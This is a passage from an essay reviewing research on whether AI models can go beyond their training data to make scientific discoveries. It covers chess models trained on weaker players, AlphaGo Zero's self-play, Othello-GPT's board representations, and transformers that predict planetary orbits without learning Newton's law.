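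Balani and Panda's own example is Planck's introduction of fixed amounts of energy in 1900. They say that Planck needed no imagined bodily experience, which seems right. They also say that he had no data to compress and was reacting to the infinite energy that classical physics predicted, and they conclude that a machine must suffer physical consequences for its errors before it can abandon a rule. But Planck did have data, and the infinity became a central problem for physicists only later. In October 1900 Heinrich Rubens told him about new measurements that disagreed with the formula he favoured. Planck found a formula that fitted them, and only then looked for a derivation, which led him to the fixed amounts of energy. His case is evidence against the need for imagined sensation, but it fits the compression view better than Balani and Panda acknowledge.

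Farmer describes a model that could read images and was given a figure from a theory of gravitational waves. The model proposed that the mathematics in it was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, then checked the proposal. Farmer presents this single, self-reported episode as evidence that such an inference is possible, not that models make it reliably. Recognising that two existing structures are the same also differs from proposing a new law, though Einstein partly did both when he identified gravity with acceleration.

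In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) ran a more controlled test of one part of the jump, abandoning the obvious answer. In their simplest problem, the data supply a starting set and a final set with one element each, and the model has to fill in a set between them. The obvious answer is a set with one element. The added rules require an operation on the middle set that changes something, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves in place the element linked to the starting set. Two elements are not enough, because one must stay in place and the other has nothing to swap with. The rules allow at most three, so the only answer is a set containing the linked element and two new ones that swap places.

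Shi and colleagues tested fourteen models on larger problems of this kind. Under the rules, the models gave the obvious answer only once in 13,300 attempts, and on the main set three commercial models were right in 159 of 162 attempts. This is good evidence that models can abandon a default answer and invent elements that are absent from the data. But the researchers supplied the rules that excluded the default, much as Lowry supplied his program with a constant speed of light, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself which rules to impose. Shi and colleagues make the same reservation and say that the broader question is whether a model can propose the constraints.

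### Choosing questions and principles

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, treat that choice as central to their diagnosis. The four physicists and engineers, from the Technion in Israel and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sort discoveries into three rough categories. Category A covers new solutions and capabilities, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Category B covers new equations and laws, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Category C covers new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. They find AI contributions in categories A and B but none in C.

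They do not think that AI lacks creativity. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space", they write, and the harder task is to judge which new idea will be worth the effort of developing it, a measure they call the payoff-per-effort ratio. Leading physicists often judge this by a gut feeling that they rarely write down, so a language model has little text to learn it from. Training makes the problem worse, in their view, because next-token prediction and human grading both favour answers that look sensible to the existing field, and an important new theory often looks wrong to that field for years.

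Einstein's route to general relativity supports this diagnosis better than it supports Zahavy's. He had several attractive principles that conflicted, and he struggled mostly to decide which to keep, which to suspend and when to go back. He could not have decided whether to give up the equivalence principle or the conservation of momentum by imagining the lift again. Norton likewise attributes Einstein's confidence in his strange ideas to long preparatory work, and describes the moments of insight as rare. Einstein thought that part of the skill could be practised. In a 1916 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Einstein's Philosophy of Science*, he warned that useful concepts gain such authority that people forget their origins, and recommended analysing them. Philosophers do this in writing, so language models have many examples of it.

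Shalyt and colleagues' diagnosis is hard to falsify, because scientific taste is difficult to measure before a theory succeeds and easy to attribute to someone afterwards. They also repeat the story that Einstein constructed general relativity from principles and only then sought evidence, but his use of Mercury's orbit contradicts this.

Their remedies include training models to pursue an unpopular hypothesis for a long time, rewarding simpler theories, and connecting models to algebra software that can check whether a proposed principle is consistent. Like Zahavy, they recommend world models, but as one aid among several, trained on measurements from many scientific instruments. Zahavy wants a simulation in which the system can intervene, for example by cutting the lift's cable, and he sees interactive video models such as Genie as a first step. He also warns that accurate prediction is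 not enough, citing experiments in which a network predicted orbits without learning Newton's law.

Shalyt and colleagues propose testing systems in artificial worlds with invented laws, which would remove the problem of leakage. Researchers could use these worlds to compare the two diagnoses. One system could act inside such a world while another received only written reports of the same experiments. If the second system found the laws as often as the first, Zahavy's requirement would be hard to defend. If both failed until someone told them which principles to try, both would lack the ability that Shalyt and colleagues describe.

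## Board games: learning from weaker players and learning without them

Board games are artificial worlds with known laws, and players' results against one another measure their skill. Researchers can therefore control what a model learns from and check whether it plays better than its teachers. One chess model that learned only by imitation plays several hundred rating points above any player it imitated, which refutes one version of the human ceiling. The model avoids mistakes that vary from player to player, but this doesn't help it avoid a mistake that every player makes.

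### A chess model stronger than its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on games from the chess website Lichess. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms every individual who produced its data. From about a billion games played in 2023, they kept only games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, depending on the model. Each network had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The training data included the moves and result of each game, but no rules, pictures of the board or ratings.

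Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although one passage of the paper gives about 1450 for the first. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95 points in 100 games. Zhang and colleagues set Stockfish's ratings through games against programs that imitate human players, so the comparison with people is indirect, but that can't explain such a wide gap.

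The models surpassed their teachers only when they played their likeliest moves. A setting called temperature, τ, controls this. If the network gives move i the probability pᵢ, the program plays it with probability

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

At a temperature τ of 1, the probabilities do not change. As τ approaches 0, the program almost always plays the most likely move. The models reached a rating of 1500 at τ = 0.001.

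At τ = 1, even a perfect imitator cannot beat its best teacher if all teachers contribute equally in every position. Its move probabilities are the average of theirs, so its expected result is the average of their expected results, which cannot exceed the best teacher's. At a low temperature, the model instead plays the move with the most combined support from the teachers, which amounts to a majority vote.

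Suppose that players choose the best move 40 per cent of the time and spread the remaining 60 per cent evenly over six errors. They go wrong more often than not, yet the best move is four times as common as any single error, so a model that always takes the commonest move makes no errors at all. Now suppose instead that half of all choices fall on the same tempting error, 40 per cent on the best move, and 2 per cent on each of five others. The model then finds the best move this often:

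| Temperature | Six scattered errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

With a shared error, the vote makes the model worse than the people it learned from.

In the actual games the improvement was smaller. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent for the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and that the vote removes blunders specific to individual players.

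The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They found that moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose, which fits this explanation. But the comparison covers only three models, and only positions that occurred more than 100 times, mostly in openings and endgames. After about the fifteenth move, most positions occur only once in the data, so there is no majority move to learn. The network has to infer what players would do from similar positions, which requires representing positions in some useful way.

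### Errors that every teacher shares

The majority vote works only if the right answer is already in the training data and appears there more often than any particular wrong one. The assumption of universal time was a more extreme case than the shared error in the table. A model trained on the physics of 1904 would give the alternative almost no probability, and lowering the temperature would reduce that probability further. Zhang and colleagues express the same reservation about their result, writing that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

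The chess model therefore shows that an imitator can exceed the best individual in its data, but not that it can exceed what all those individuals knew between them.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with some of the same researchers, examines what happens when errors are shared. It distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources: averaging out mistakes, selecting the right expert and combining what several experts know. The researchers tested each with invented facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs, and a small language model learned to predict the text.

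Averaging worked as it had in chess. With 100 experts who each knew only a fifth of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. About 20 experts agreed on the correct answer to each question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

Selection can succeed where most people share a misconception, provided that those who know better write more about the subject. If 90 people repeat a popular error once each and 10 specialists give the correct answer 20 times each, the text contains 200 correct statements and 90 wrong ones. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that the model can beat both only if

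E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

where r is the quality of an expert's answer to a question, g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, the better-informed expert on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. In the experiments each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, yet with enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

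Combining knowledge was harder. One expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's capital, but neither could name the capital of the country where the person was born. The model had learned nearly all the separate facts and had seen 80,000 two-step examples in which a single expert knew both facts. It still correctly answered only 34 per cent of questions that required combining two experts' knowledge, compared with 20 per cent for guesses based on which words occur together. Varying the wording of the separate facts raised the score to 37 per cent. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer raised it above 60 per cent, because this split the question into two that individual experts could answer.

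A model that worked in written steps might make this kind of combination from the literature of 1904, by connecting Lorentz's exact transformation with Poincaré's procedure for setting clocks. But neither man could have supplied the decision to treat the resulting times as equally valid. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out what they call skill discovery, and a new theory would usually fall into that category.

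### Learning from the rules alone

A program can also learn without human teachers. In October 2017, Silver and Hassabis announced in *AlphaGo Zero* a program that had learned Go without any human games. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had first learned from human experts' moves, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In the full account, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues give as one motive that human data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it.

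The program AlphaGo Zero learned in a loop.

1. A neural network looks at a position and gives each move a probability, p, and the position a value, v, which estimates who will win.
2. Before each move, a search explores 1,600 continuations, using the rules to find the position that each one leads to and the network to judge it. The search produces new move probabilities, π, which are usually better than p because they take account of what happens next.
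3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, by reducing

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty for large parameters. The next search then starts from a better network.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that used human data and had beaten leading professionals 60 to 0 online.

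Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted them more accurately than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Being better at predicting expert moves did not make the network better at the game, as Silver and Sutton's argument for grounded rewards would lead us to expect. AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It mastered ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, late in its training, though human beginners learn about them early.

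The successor AlphaZero applied the method to other games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours, and defeated a world-champion program in each. AlphaZero used the same learning method and network design for all three games. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so AlphaZero had to learn each game from the beginning.

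These programs did not learn from human text, so they can't refute a ceiling on models that do.

### The rules as grounding

AlphaGo Zero was grounded by feedback from the rules of Go. The program used the rules to score each finished game and, during search, to work out what position would follow from any move. Much of its strength came from the second use. Without search, the trained network had a rating of 3,055 on Silver and colleagues' scale, slightly below the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, the program reached 5,185.

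Nobody could have given a learner the rules of physics in 1904, because physicists were still trying to find them. A programmer of the time would have built a simulator from Newton's mechanics. A program that played billions of games in it would have become very good at Newton's mechanics without ever encountering a case where speeds don't simply add. Self-play improves decisions under the given rules but can't reveal that those rules are wrong.

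DeepMind's 2019 program MuZero partly removes this restriction. It learned by itself to predict the consequences of moves, and it matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi. But it still played in an environment that applied the real rules and reported the winner. The equivalent for a physicist is an experiment, whose outcome depends on laws that nobody has written down. Experiments are much slower than 19 games a second, and they can give wrong results, as Kaufmann's measurements of electrons did in 1906. Go also has a final score, whereas no measurement could have decided between Lorentz's completed theory and Einstein's. Mathematics is more like Go, since a proof checker can apply agreed rules quickly.

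### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A program could play better than people by calculating more, without having any ideas they lack. Two studies looked inside AlphaZero to find out whether this was true of it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns that appeared in the network during training, though it had never seen a human game. At least some of what people know about chess therefore comes from the game itself rather than from human tradition.

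Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with inferior lines it had considered, and searched for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separated the two. They kept a concept only if examples of it could teach a weaker network to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions, a test that eliminated 97.6 per cent of candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because patterns in AlphaZero's games described them no better than patterns in human games did.

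Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to a square it could have reached at once. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which in one line of play made it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster who attempted this puzzle had moved the bishop directly to the final square, but later acknowledged the point of provoking the pawn move first.

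Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement was one more correct answer. The researchers counted a move as correct only if it was AlphaZero's choice, and no comparison group of grandmasters studied ordinary positions instead. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but missed a related one after the lesson. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says more cautiously that the results "suggest an improvement".

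The comments are more informative than the scores, since the grandmasters could explain why the unfamiliar moves were good. Schut and colleagues observe that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break usual principles such as bringing the king to safety early. AlphaZero weighted those ideas differently because it had never learned the principles. A historical-cutoff model, by contrast, learns its field's principles. However, AlphaZero's discoveries concern good play under fixed rules, which the grandmasters already accepted and could use to check the discoveries.

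### A board inside a text predictor

The chess models of Zhang and colleagues had to play in positions that nobody had reached before, which raises the question of whether a network that is given only moves can represent the board. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) studied this with Othello, a simpler game. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show which colour is on each square.

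Their network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which players can place discs, and it received no information about which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal in 0.01 per cent of positions, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games with that opening was 0.02 per cent.

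They looked for the board with a probe, a separate small program used to read some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes its input. The probe had to determine whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained network, while a probe of the same kind was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network. The comparison is needed because a sufficiently powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, in which case it would have succeeded on the untrained network too.

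A probe can find information that the network does not use, so Li and colleagues also intervened. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one changed square, such as a black disc in place of a white one, and let the network continue. Judged against the legal moves on the altered board, its predictions contained an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if it had gone on predicting moves for the original board. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 mistakes against 2.59. The network could not have memorised games that led to those boards, so it must have calculated the moves from its representation of the board.

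The first successful probes were fairly complicated, because simpler linear ones, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the linear probes failed because the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, so a black disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next. A linear probe works when the discs are labelled this way, and researchers can alter the network's representation of the board by adding a single list of numbers to the activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the finding to seven types of language model. In some cases, all seven reached up to 99 per cent accuracy at identifying board positions without labelled examples.

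*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the Othello-GPT result with an eavesdropper who hears only the moves of a game, calls out legal next moves, and is found to have arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the board. The eavesdropper's situation is close to that of Bender and Koller's octopus, which heard only messages. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that training on symbols alone cannot produce a representation of the state behind them. It is an easy case, however, because the moves completely determine the board, while human writing leaves out much of the state of the world.

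### Local rules and partial maps

The probes show that the network represents the board, but they don't show how it computes it. Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT relies on a bag of heuristics, meaning many separate local rules that each update a few squares when certain discs and moves occur together. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) had reported that a linear probe works even on a one-layer version of the network. A one-layer network has little room to replay a game move by move, so this result fits the idea that the network uses heuristics.

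The two descriptions are compatible. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to predict legal moves, and local rules could handle both steps. A person who flips discs by hand also applies a local rule, along one line of squares at a time. But the person applies the same rule everywhere, while the network may have learned many rules that cover the usual cases and fail on others. It would then resemble the network that adds correctly across exactly three columns.

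If a model has a single consistent board, it should allow the same continuations after two different orders of moves that lead to the same position. Keyon Vafa and colleagues developed tests of this kind of coherence in 2024. They also trained a model on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It nearly always gave valid turns, but the street map implied by its predictions contained streets that do not exist, and it handled detours badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an Othello model trained on random games passed the coherence tests, while one trained on championship games failed.

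*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that a model recovers the structure of its world only as far as its data require. It distinguishes a weak sense of "world model", in which a probe can read the state of the world from the model's activations, from a strong sense, in which the model is also coherent, uses that state and generalizes to new situations. It finds that language models mostly have weak world models, and have strong ones only where the data are dense enough. It also suggests that a program built around a language model could keep an explicit map or simulation outside the network, where people could inspect it.

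Li and colleagues' championship collection supplied about 112,000 training games, some 180 times fewer than the random collection, so the comparison can't show whether the championship model failed because of the number of games or their kind. Random legal games include many strange positions that force a network to learn the general rule. Both possibilities are worrying for a model trained on old physics, because the surviving text is scarce and physicists, like championship players, mostly explored lines that already looked promising.

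A discoverer needs more than a complete representation of the board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) examines the AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that the Othello work shows that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. It accepts that the network uses a representation of the board within Othello, but argues that a system can reason well with a model it has acquired and still lack a way to obtain another one. Othello-GPT acquired its model from 20 million games under unchanging rules, whereas Einstein had to replace a model that worked almost everywhere. The inductive bias probe, which has been run on both Othello and planetary orbits, comes closer to testing this ability because it examines which rules a trained network falls back on when it learns a new task from a few examples.

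## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

In 1609 Johannes Kepler announced that Mars moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted the planet's position well but gave no reason for the shape of its path. In 1687 Isaac Newton derived such orbits from a law of gravity:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also explains falling stones, the tides and the pull of the planets on one another, none of which follows from the elliptical shape of an orbit.

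In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that a network that had learned to predict orbits had not learned Newton's law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed this to the network's design. They trained other networks that represented either ellipses or forces, depending on how many past positions each network could use.

### Good orbits, wrong forces

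Vafa and his co-authors, at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets. They left out the forces between planets, which are weak, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. They recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months on a map 100 astronomical units wide (one unit is the earth's distance from the sun). They divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, to turn the positions into tokens.

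They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token in these sequences. It had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions were very accurate. One step ahead, the average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from simply repeating a planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

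To test whether the network had learned anything about gravity, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, briefly training it further to predict the force on a planet. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1 per cent of the points and had the network predict the rest. A network that already represented each planet's distance from the sun should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. For comparison, a simple program given the true positions, velocities and masses did well with the same examples by using the forces at the two most similar labelled points.

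In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the network had to predict only the strength of the force. The researchers passed its answers to a program for symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a table of numbers. They did this for five samples of the answers, which they called galaxies, and obtained five formulas:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
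|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The second and fifth can only give values between 0.54 and 1, whereas the true force on a planet 0.3 astronomical units from a star is nearly 20,000 times what it would be at 42 units. The same search found Newton's law all five times when the researchers applied it to the comparison program's answers.

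Vafa and his co-authors conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are better evidence that the network failed than of how. All five samples came from one network's answers about the same set of solar systems, and a search that finds no good short formula is likely to return a different bad one each time. It is safer to conclude that the network's answers follow no short law.

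The task was also harder than it looks because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its positions contain no information about that mass. A light planet and a heavy one follow the same path round a star. The researchers partly allowed for this by rescaling the forces on the eight planets so that mass dropped out. In the larger test, they supplied two correct values for every system, enough to fix a constant factor. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion round a common centre should reveal both masses. This time the search returned m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance but is still not Newton's law.

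### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that a physicist could calculate from an orbit. The inductive bias probe is a more general test. A few examples never determine the answers to new cases, so the answers a learner gives for those cases reveal its inductive bias.

Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a state space, Φ, and a mapping, φ, that assigns a state in Φ to each input x. For orbits, an input is a list of positions, and the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A task is consistent with the world model if the correct answer y depends only on the state:

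y = g(φ(x))

for some function g. This definition describes the structure of the subject matter and leaves open what is inside the network. The probe tests whether the network generalises as a learner would if it used those states.

A counter on a row of numbered squares gives a small example, adapted from one of their experiments. The counter starts on square 1, each input is a list of moves, and the state is the square where the counter ends up. Take four inputs:

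- a: right (square 2)
- b: right, right, left (square 2)
- c: right, right (square 3)
- d: right, stay, right (square 3)

The tester tosses a coin for each square to label it 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the network on a few labelled lists, and records the copy's answers for other lists. The tester then repeats this with new labels and a fresh copy. If m(x) is the network's answer to input x, the two measures are

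R = P[m(x) = m(x′)] for pairs in the same state

D = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′)] for pairs in different states

where P is the proportion of cases over all the repetitions. R measures whether the network respects states and D whether it distinguishes them. Four imaginary learners would score as follows:

| Learner | R | D |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the square | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gives every input the same answer | 1 | 0 |
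| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Looks only at the last move | 0.75 | 0.25 |

D is 0.5 for the first learner because the coin gives two different squares the same label half the time. The last learner cannot tell a, c and d apart, since all three end with a move to the right. It always gives c and d the same answer, but a and b agree only by chance, so R is 0.75. Of the four pairs from different squares, a always agrees with c and d, while b agrees with each of them half the time, so D is 0.25. Only the learner that tracks the square does as well as possible on both measures.

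On a version with five squares, the researchers' transformer always chose a legal next move, but it scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, on a scale adjusted so that 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running summary at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a transformer trained much like Othello-GPT scored 0.70 and 0.62, but its first choice was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. The networks had kept about as much information about the board as the original task required. They tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, some got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

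A model can score low at distinguishing states even when it represents them well. Two Othello boards may differ by a single disc, and a learner that represents both perfectly may still give them the same label because it tends to give similar boards similar answers. Training the transformer to predict moves lowered its score for distinguishing boards, from 0.84 to 0.62. But the same training raised its accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent on the new task of saying whether black or white had more discs, so it had learned something useful about the board.

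Vafa and his co-authors also report that networks with better probe scores did better on three such tasks, but they give the correlations without a plus or minus sign. The scores in their tables imply that the correlations with accuracy are negative on all three, mainly because one untrained network had the highest combined probe score and did worst or almost worst on each task. The probe is a reasonable test of whether a network generalises by state, but these results do not show that it predicts success on new tasks.

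The researchers made 100 small orbit tasks with 100 examples each. In each task, the correct answer was a randomly weighted sum of the quantities in the state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states. Some of the sums included planetary masses that the network could not have known, but the network trained on pairs of similar mass also did poorly, even when given two correct answers from each system it had to complete.

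### Three language models

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and the correct force at ten of them. They had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and did not say what they were.

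Anyone who suspects an inverse-square law can check it against the sample prompt. One labelled position is (−26.06, −7.01), so r² is about 728. Multiplying that by the listed outcome, 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, gives 0.0212, and a second labelled point gives the same product. At the final position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is about 657, so the answer should be 0.0212 divided by 657, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

Most of the models' predictions were nevertheless poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them, though it returned simpler formulas than it had for the orbit network. Newton's law certainly appeared many times in the training data of all three models. Their failure suggests that a model can fail to use a law it has learned when the question doesn't name the quantity. However, five solar systems is a small sample, and the result is weak evidence about later models or models that can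 write and run programs to try out formulas.

### Three changes to the network

Liu and colleagues at Stanford traced the orbit network's failure to three features of its design. The first was the 7,000 bins. A transformer stores an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that training adjusts. These embeddings start out random, so at first the network treats neighbouring bins as no more alike than bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and it has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

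Liu and his co-authors looked for this map in the network that Vafa's group had released. They used a linear probe to read each bin's coordinate from its embedding. The probe's R², the share of the variation it accounts for, was about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect map. (This R² is unrelated to the R of the inductive bias probe.) In the coordinates the probe recovered, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network with a poor map cannot calculate the force reliably, because the force depends on distance.

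They studied the problem further in simple waves in one dimension, where the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

with V the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Halving the number of bins reduces the error by a factor of about 2.5, slightly more than doubling the data does. Larger embeddings hardly helped beyond about eight numbers per token. The simplest remedy was to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates themselves.

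The diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. Liu and his colleagues acknowledge that the network could have stored the map in a form a linear probe cannot read. It probably did to some extent, because it could not have predicted orbits so accurately without some usable information about which bins are neighbours.

Using coordinates directly caused a second problem. To predict far ahead, a network has to use its own predictions as inputs, so small errors accumulate. Bins limit these errors because each prediction has to fall in one of them. Without bins, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Training the network to predict the exact next position from past positions with random noise added taught it to recover from slightly wrong inputs. The orbits had average radii between 0.5 and 2, and noise of 0.1 worked best. With that much noise, coordinates gave better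 predictions than bins at every size of training set. Without noise, coordinates could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, which may explain why Vafa's group had found that bins worked better.

These two changes produced an accurate network, but one that still did not represent forces well. The third change was to shorten the context, the number of past positions the network can use, from 100 to 2. Liu and his co-authors chose 2 because of a property of Newton's mechanics. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

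r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ × Δt²

where r is now the planet's position as seen from the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the sun. Suppose that GM is 1, the time step is 0.2, the planet is at (1, 0) and its previous position was (0.980, −0.199). The straight line leads to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity moves the planet 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is the correct next point on a circular orbit. Nothing earlier is needed.

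Liu and his co-authors then used linear probes to look inside the networks for two sets of quantities. One set described the force, and the other described the ellipse by its longest and shortest radii and a vector pointing to the planet's closest approach to the sun. The best R² values were as follows.

| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

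At context lengths in between, the networks moved steadily from one description to the other. A network with a long context fits a curve to the whole path and continues it, as Kepler did, while a network with a context of two has to work out how the path bends at each point, as Newton did. The networks with long contexts also predicted better, because a small error in one position matters less when there are many others to fit.

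### How much physics the changes supplied

Continuous coordinates and training noise build in very little physical knowledge. The first assumes that nearby points are alike, and the second that measurements may be slightly wrong. Both assumptions would be sensible for almost any moving object.

Using a context of two assumes that the present position and velocity are enough to determine what happens next, which was a central insight of Newton's mechanics. A researcher who did not know this could try many context lengths, but comparing their predictions would give no reason to choose two, since the longer contexts predicted better. Liu and his co-authors selected the Newtonian network because they already knew what they wanted to find.

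The assumption worked because their simulated data gave every sun the same mass, so GM was 1 in every orbit. Vafa's group had used stars whose masses varied tenfold. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not the strength of its star's pull, so a network would need at least one more position to handle those systems. The short-context result therefore does not fix the experiment as Vafa's group ran it.

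The probe results for force also need careful interpretation, because rearranging the equation for the next position gives each component of the force as a weighted sum of three successive positions, divided by Δt². A linear probe can therefore recover these components almost automatically from a network that has two positions and accurately calculates the third. The probe could also recover the strength of the force, which is better evidence because it is not a weighted sum of positions. To predict well, the network must have learned how the sun's pull changes with distance, at least over the distances in its training data.

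Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe or fine-tune their network on a few examples of force, so they have not shown that it would pass the test the earlier network failed. They do not report its accuracy at distances outside the training range. They believe a network of the Newtonian kind would extrapolate to completely unfamiliar cases, but they call this speculation. They also point out that such a network does not output an equation, and that a researcher has to know which quantities to probe for.

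### Programs built to find equations

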